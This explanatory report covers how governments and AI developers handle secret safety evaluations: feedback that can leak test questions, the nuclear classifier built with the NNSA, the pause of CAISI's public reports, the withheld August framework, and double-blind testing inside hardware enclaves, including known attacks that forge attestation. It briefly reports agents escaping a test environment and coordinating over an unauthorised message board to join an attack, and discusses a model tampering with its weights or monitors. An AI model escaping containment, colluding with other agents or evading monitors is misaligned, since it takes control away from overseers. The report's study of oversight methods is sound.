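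Developers and governments may want to keep logs for different lengths of time. A developer would like its model's answers destroyed soon, especially those from a version with reduced safeguards, because they reveal what its unreleased model can do. But federal law forbids a US agency to destroy official records without a schedule approved by the National Archives. Early destruction would also leave no evidence if somebody later disputed the score. One compromise is to keep the transcripts sealed at the government site and destroy the extra copies on the test machines, which are the most likely to go missing.

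### What a developer can learn from questions it may not see

Under the June order, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Budd. Feedback detailed enough to help an engineer may also reveal the test questions.

| What the government hands back | What the developer can do with it | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|
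| A score | Compare versions of the model | Little at first; more if the developer can ask for many scores |
| A risk category, such as "high" for cyber | Delay the release or restrict the customers | Roughly where the government sets its limits |
| A description of the weakness | Retrain the model or build a filter for it | The subject of the questions, and perhaps the method of attack |
| A derived tool, such as a list of warning signs | Detect similar requests from real users | Whatever a reader can work out from the tool |

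An engineer who sees only a score can tell that something is wrong but not where to look. Anthropic had a similar problem with the government's letter of June 2026, and could not train a filter until it knew what the workaround was.

In a hacking test, an agent may also find a real flaw in software that millions of people use, and the software's maker can't fix it if the transcript stays classified. In July the White House launched a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE to collect and rank such flaws. *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, notes that the White House has not named the participating companies or the terms of their participation. It is not publicly known whether flaws found in classified tests go into the clearinghouse.

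### The nuclear classifier

The best public example of a derived tool is the nuclear classifier that Anthropic built from the NNSA's list of warning signs. The list showed the company what worrying conversations look like without revealing the secret information behind the warning signs.

Checking the classifier was difficult because each side had information that it couldn't show the other. The NNSA had to protect its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They worked around this with invented conversations:

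1. The agency gave Anthropic some example prompts.
2. Anthropic used them to generate a larger set, some harmful and some harmless. The set contained more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
3. Anthropic ran the classifier on the set and sent the results to the agency.
4. The agency checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.
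5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and the two sides repeated the process.

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and was right 96.2% of the time overall. The only errors were the missed 5.2% of harmful prompts, which made up 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful. In a set of 300, that leaves only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

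That uncertainty matters because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If 10 in every 100,000 were dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 3.6% would mean about 3,600 false alarms for the nine or ten real cases the classifier caught. The true false-alarm rate may be far lower, but the test was too small and included too many harmful prompts to show it.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real traffic. It flagged deliberately worrying prompts sent by some of the company's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified the wrongly flagged ones about the Middle East as discussions of the news. Anthropic has not published a false-alarm rate for real use, so outsiders can't tell how many false alarms the second system has to catch.

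Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The method would also suit other fields in which the government knows the danger signs and companies have the users. But the tool needs updating as users find new ways to phrase their questions, so it depends on the agency and the company continuing to cooperate. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) raised the possibility that the order might affect the joint nuclear work.

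A filter also protects only the service it runs on. It cannot stop someone who has stolen the weights, and it does not remove the knowledge from the model.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

Feedback to a developer can stay private, but the public also has an interest in the results. CAISI used to publish some of its findings, including an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

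The security concern is reasonable for some reports. A detailed account of how a model completed a hacking exercise could help an attacker do the same, and criminals can learn from a high score which model to try. But a public report can leave out the methods and still give the model's results.

The concern is weakest for models that anyone can download. China's government can run its own tests on DeepSeek's models, so CAISI reveals little by publishing their scores. Senator Budd argued that CAISI's reports had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models and had shown how those models compared with American ones.

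The pause continued into November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carried the same Associated Press investigation, reported that officials had also recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. If the White House can both influence a release and keep the test results to itself, outsiders cannot check whether the decision followed from the results.

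### The fight over the August framework

The White House has also kept its voluntary framework of August 2026 secret, though the framework sets out a procedure rather than test questions or results. An official acknowledged that it was unclassified but told Axios "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House did not answer Semafor's request to explain its reasons, according to the outlet's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

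Groups that usually disagree about regulation objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports both criticisms and Representative Lori Trahan's proposal to give oversight of advanced AI to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

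Some critics also see an unfair advantage for the large companies that officials briefed. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the White House left out most open-source developers, but the framework excludes open-weight models, which makes the omission less important. Even for the companies that took part, the advantage may be modest. They commented on a draft, but by September they were essentially relying on memory for its contents, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Smaller developers of closed models have a stronger complaint, because they have to decide whether to volunteer for a review whose terms they haven't seen.

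Protect Democracy asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It says it wants only the text of the framework, the terms, the participants and the legal authority, not the classified benchmark or the thresholds. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), these pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

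On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to a narrowed request. One was a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government withheld it under Exemption 1 (properly classified information), Exemption 3 (information that another law protects) and Exemption 5 (privileged discussions within the government). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

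The use of Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified, though the document may have a few classified passages, or officials may have classified it later. Exemption 5 also fits poorly because it mainly protects advice given before a decision, and the White House had already called the framework complete and presented it to companies. A judge could still accept either claim after reading the document.

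The government has a case for keeping parts of the system secret. If it published the threshold for a covered model, developers could train their models to score just below it, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the NSA. Publishing how a company applies for a review, which office decides and how to appeal would cause neither problem.

Protect Democracy also contrasts the government's silence with the response to the Hugging Face break-in of July. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how its models had escaped from their test environment. The same day, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Other testers could use these findings to check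 their own systems, but they can't know whether the government's reviews cover the same behaviour.

The comparison shows that testers can publish a detailed account of a serious failure within about six weeks, though it is a little unfair because a company describing its own accident has no weapons secrets to protect. The complaint alleges that Congress has not seen the framework either. If so, the fear of informing foreign adversaries does not fully explain the secrecy, because the government could show the classified parts to the intelligence committees in private.

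## Testing inside hardware enclaves that hide each side's secrets

A remote test exposes the questions to the developer, and a test at a government site exposes the model's weights to the host. A secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer, could avoid both problems. Each side sends its secret to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave decrypts both secrets, runs a program that both sides have approved, and releases only the agreed result. In the summer of 2026, Google and two outside evaluators tested a commercial model this way. The method worked for a small model and a fixed set of prompts, though the evaluators still had to trust Google in several respects.

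*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing ways of testing closed models were especially poor at protecting evaluators' secrets. The 2026 trials were mainly meant to fix that weakness.

### How an enclave hides data from the machine's owner

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how the chip maker AMD stops the owner of a cloud computer from reading customers' data in the computer's memory. A security processor inside the chip creates a random key for each enclave. Circuits on the chip use the key to encrypt data sent to memory and decrypt it when it returns. The owner's software never receives the key, so it can read only scrambled data.

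Encryption alone does not stop the owner from interfering. If a program keeps a running count of correct answers, the owner could save an encrypted copy of that part of memory and restore it later, lowering the count without being able to read it. AMD's chips therefore record which enclave each part of memory belongs to, and raise an error if the owner's software tampers with it. The owner can still switch the enclave off, and may learn a little from the timing of its activity.

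### How attestation works

Hiding the memory is no use if the program inside sends the secrets out. Before handing anything over, each side needs to know which software the enclave is running. Trask and colleagues describe three parts to this check:

- **Measured software.** As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before passing control to it. The chip signs the hashes with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for each chip's key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.
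- **Reproducible builds.** A hash shows that the software is some fixed file, but not what the file does. If the programmers publish their source code and a build process that always produces the same file, anyone can rebuild it and compare hashes. A single honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.
- **Independent checking.** Each side checks the signature and the hashes for itself, or asks someone it trusts to do so. It also sends the enclave a random number to include in the signed report, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new.

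The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. Each side uses this key to set up an encrypted connection, so its secrets can go only to the enclave it has just checked.

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. As Asad and colleagues point out, a program with a hidden back door still gets a valid report. The software can also change after the chip has signed the report. If an administrator could log in remotely and alter the program, the hashes in the report would no longer match what was running. Builders of enclaves therefore remove remote logins, keyboards and screens.

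### Whom the two sides still have to trust

| Who | What they could do | What guards against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Sign a false report or build in a weakness | Nothing in the system itself |
| Whoever holds the machine | Tamper with the hardware | Locks and guards, since the chip's guarantees don't cover physical attacks |
| Authors of the enclave's software | Leave a flaw that lets data out | Published code that others can inspect and rebuild |
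| Whoever checks the signed reports | Approve a false one | Each side can do its own checking |
| The other participant | Hide a leak in its code | Approval by both sides and limits on hidden code |

The chip maker's role is the hardest to reduce, because the lowest layers of software on the chip are closed and nobody else can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues say these layers are the same for every customer, so the machine's owner cannot alter them to target one victim. That would not protect against a dishonest chip maker.

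### The seven steps of a double-blind evaluation

Enclaves were invented to protect one customer from the owner of the machine. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer does not see the questions and the evaluator does not see the weights, so the enclave has to protect two users of the same machine from each other.

Trask and colleagues start from an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could agree on a short program that reads both balances, outputs who is richer and deletes everything else. Each would check the signed hash to confirm that the enclave was running that program, then send in their own balance.

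A model test can work the same way, with weights and questions in place of balances, but the programs are partly secret too. The code that runs a model can reveal its architecture, and the code that marks the answers can reveal an evaluator's methods. OpenMined's software, PySyft, handles this in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers the questions and the test code. Both confirm that they want to go ahead.
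2. One of them starts an enclave, perhaps on a rented cloud machine, and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can give the other a fake model or fake questions to practise with.
5. Each side uploads its real code and secret material, and can black out parts of the code.
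6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code, together with a signed statement about the blacked-out parts, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

The signed statement in step 6 lets one side approve code it cannot read. Even when a model's design is secret, its program consists largely of simple operations, such as adding tables of numbers, that open-source libraries supply. An OpenMined tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden code uses only functions on an approved list, none of which can reach the network. The evaluator then knows the hidden code can't send the questions anywhere, even without knowing what it calculates.

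The result has to leave the enclave, and hidden code could put secrets in it. The developer's code could copy questions into the result, but this would do no harm if only the evaluator received it. The evaluator's code might copy some of the weights into the result if it could read them, so the two sides should agree on a maximum size for the result. In the invented example, 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about two megabytes, a millionth of the size of the weights.

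### The 2024 trial with stand-ins

OpenMined first tried the method in 2024 with the British institute and Anthropic, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model from OpenAI, in place of one of its own. The institute supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions. They ran the test in Microsoft's cloud on an NVIDIA H100, the first AI chip to support enclaves.

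The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files in, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a looser figure for the running time, under two hours.

The trial showed that a company and a government body could agree on a computation and have an enclave enforce the agreement. But it protected no real secrets. If the secrets had been real, it would have mattered that Anthropic could read the institute's test code and that the outside researcher could see the model's full architecture.

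Beers and Toner concluded prematurely that companies could no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse access. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial missed its main goal, which was for two organisations to trust an enclave with secrets they really wanted to keep.

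### The 2026 trials with a Google model

Google reached that goal in the summer of 2026 and announced it on 27 August. Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one after the other.

The first was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

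The enclave ran on a machine in Google's cloud with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. Google sent in the weights, and AVERI sent in the encrypted prompts. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers outside the enclave, so Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers.

AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and several other developers.

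Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. This appears to be the first time a government body has tested a foreign company's closed model while each side hid its material from the other. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect the method to matter most for cyber tests and tests by governments.

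Google took less risk than the term "double-blind" might suggest. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in its family and had been generally available since July 2025, and its weights stayed in Google's own cloud. The new protection in these trials was for the evaluators' prompts.

Even the published equipment list can reveal something about the model's size. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so if the whole model was in that memory at two bytes per parameter, it had fewer than 40 billion parameters. A developer testing an unreleased model might want to keep its size private.

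### What AVERI had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues, who include staff of Google and AVERI, admit several gaps between the design and the trial. Rewriting the model's code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering work, so some of Google's own functions stayed in. AVERI knew and accepted that it therefore could not inspect all of the code or confine it to the approved list.

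Independent builders also couldn't reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build includes private signing keys. Google does publish the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

Together, these gaps weaken the announcement's claim that Google could not see the prompts. Google owned the model, the machine, some of the unread code and the service that verified the enclave. It could have deliberately built in a leak, and AVERI might not have noticed.

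Still, the trial was an improvement on a remote test, which can leak prompts by accident. In the enclave, Google would probably have had to cheat deliberately, with several departments involved. The trial therefore protects strongly against accidents but less well against bad faith. A government could improve on it by using a cloud company that didn't make the model and by checking the reports itself.

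Human work was the slowest part, and Trask and colleagues attribute most of the cost to legal agreements and code review, as in 2024. They would eventually like attestation to be as easy to read as the padlock in a web browser.

#### Tying the result to the released model

A signed result could also help customers check that they are using the model that passed the test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that publishes a signed record of the score with hashes of the model, the questions and the test code. When someone later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave confirms that the hashes match. The 2026 trials published only their method, so customers can't make this check for Gemini.

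### Speed and larger models

Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed at under 5%. That figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post and was not measured in the trial. NVIDIA makes the chip, so an independent measurement would be more convincing.

In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report a slightly larger slowdown of 5% to 7% for ordinary use. They work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave services, so they too have an interest in reporting a low number. But even a 7% slowdown would add less than two hours to a 24-hour test.

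Size is a bigger problem than speed. The two-terabyte model in the invented example would need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. If each server holds eight chips, that means four servers with encrypted links between them. Trask and colleagues name such clusters as their next goal. The chips in a cluster must also exchange data constantly, and according to the 2024 trial's report, the timing of those exchanges could leak facts about the model.

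NVIDIA's enclaves worked on only one chip at a time in late 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. By June 2026 the Brussels think tank Pour Demain had run GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, inside an enclave on eight newer H200 chips.

Compressing a large model to fit a small enclave is a poor solution, because the compressed model may perform worse than the one on sale. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Llama 3.1 scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test after compression to four bits per weight, compared with 58.9% uncompressed on an ordinary graphics chip. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, so compression may not explain the whole gap. Still, a 7.5-point drop would put a model that really scores 45% below the 40% limit in the invented example.

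### Attacks on enclaves

Enclaves are designed mainly to resist hostile software. Asad and colleagues state that AMD's guarantees do not cover someone who physically attacks a running machine. So a customer who distrusts the owner's software must still trust the owner not to tamper with the hardware.

Researchers have recently used several such attacks to get past enclave protections, either by interfering with a computer's memory or by listening to the connection between memory and processor. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), one of these attacks recovered a key that Intel machines use to certify themselves. Someone with such a key might be able to produce a valid-looking report for an unprotected machine. An evaluator who relied on that report would send the questions to the attacker.

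*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also describes a software-only attack on an older generation of AMD server chips. The attack extracts the root secret behind a chip's signing key, which lets an attacker forge reports. Evaluators can refuse reports from chips with such a flaw only after someone has published it.

AMD's chips now check the memory for one kind of tampering at startup, though researchers have already evaded this check with a cheap device. Asad and colleagues argue that the physical attacks confirm AMD's decision to exclude them from its guarantees. That position is reasonable for a business renting machines from a large cloud company, which would risk its reputation by stealing one customer's data. But it also means that Trask and colleagues are too optimistic when they suggest that a cloud provider would need the chip maker's help to break in, because an owner with the right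 equipment might manage alone.

### Why rival governments may trust this hardware less

In the invented example, the machine is in a government building in country A. If B sent its secret questions there, A would have the machine, plenty of time and experts from its intelligence agencies. AMD's guarantees do not cover this kind of attacker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that AI chips have not had enough real-world testing to justify confidence in their security against a well-resourced state. If existing chips have flaws that cannot be repaired, replacing them could take years.

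Guards from both countries could watch the machine, which would make physical tampering much harder, but they could not guard against the chip maker. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, so Chinese officials would have to consider whether the US government could order one of them to sign a false report. American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

Running the test once on each country's hardware makes the score more believable but puts the secrets at greater risk. Schnabl and colleagues explain why. If several makes of enclave give the same score, each side can believe the result from the one it trusts. But the weights and questions have to go into every enclave, so a single broken one leaks them.

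Between rivals, enclaves are therefore better suited to material that each side could tolerate leaking. B might send questions it planned to retire after the test, and A might use an older model. It would be unwise for A to risk its best model, or for B to risk its nuclear questions, on current hardware.

Enclaves are easier for allies to accept. Britain and Singapore already run much of their computing on American chips and clouds, so using an enclave means trusting companies they depend on anyway.

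### Which tests suit an enclave

Enclave testing works best with fixed questions, because the evaluator can finish the questions and the code in advance, both sides can review the code once, and only a small file of answers has to leave the enclave. If a second AI model marks the answers, it can run inside the enclave too. Classified questions would probably still have to stay at an approved government site, because encrypting them does not change their classification. An enclave could also work there, and would then mainly protect the developer's weights from government staff.

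Long agent tasks are much harder to run inside an enclave. A hacking test needs a practice network and often outside tools, and every connection out of the enclave is a possible leak. The evaluator could put the whole practice network inside, but then both sides would have far more software to review. Anthropic's rules of August 2026 also call for a monitor that reads the model's reasoning as the model works. The developer could not run that monitor from outside without seeing the test, so the monitor would have to be part of the approved code.

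Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave might help contain such a model. If the model altered its weights or its test environment, they write, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop immediately. Existing enclaves don't do this automatically. AMD's signed report covers the software as it was when the enclave started, so a model that tampered with the software later could leave the original hash unchanged. The designers would have to add software that keeps measuring the system, and the model might attack that too.

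**Interactive probing** is hard to approve in advance because a tester chooses each prompt after reading the last answer. If each follow-up took as long to agree on as the single computation in 2024, 20 of them would take more than nine hours. The two sides could instead approve a program that accepts any prompt, but the developer would then not know what the tester was asking, which is a risk when the model has reduced safeguards. Limiting the number of prompts would reduce that risk but also cut the probing short.

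**Studying the model's internals** is possible in an enclave but slower. Pour Demain used a tool from the British institute to record GLM-5.1's internal values as it ran, and McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave added 33% to 38% to the running time. Normally the main processor can start a prerecorded sequence of operations with one instruction per token. The recording tool needs hundreds of separate instructions, and each one must cross an encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could avoid much of this delay.

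The amount of data leaving the enclave is a harder problem. Suppose a model has 80 layers and produces 8,000 internal values in each layer for every token, at two bytes per value. For 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each, the full record would be 640 gigabytes, almost a third the size of the weights in the invented example. A file that large could hide a lot of stolen material. The developer could insist that the enclave release only summaries, but the two sides would have to decide in advance which summaries were safe, and a tester exploring an unfamiliar model often doesn't know what to look for. For tests that need this much access, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests sending inspectors to a data centre that both sides trust.
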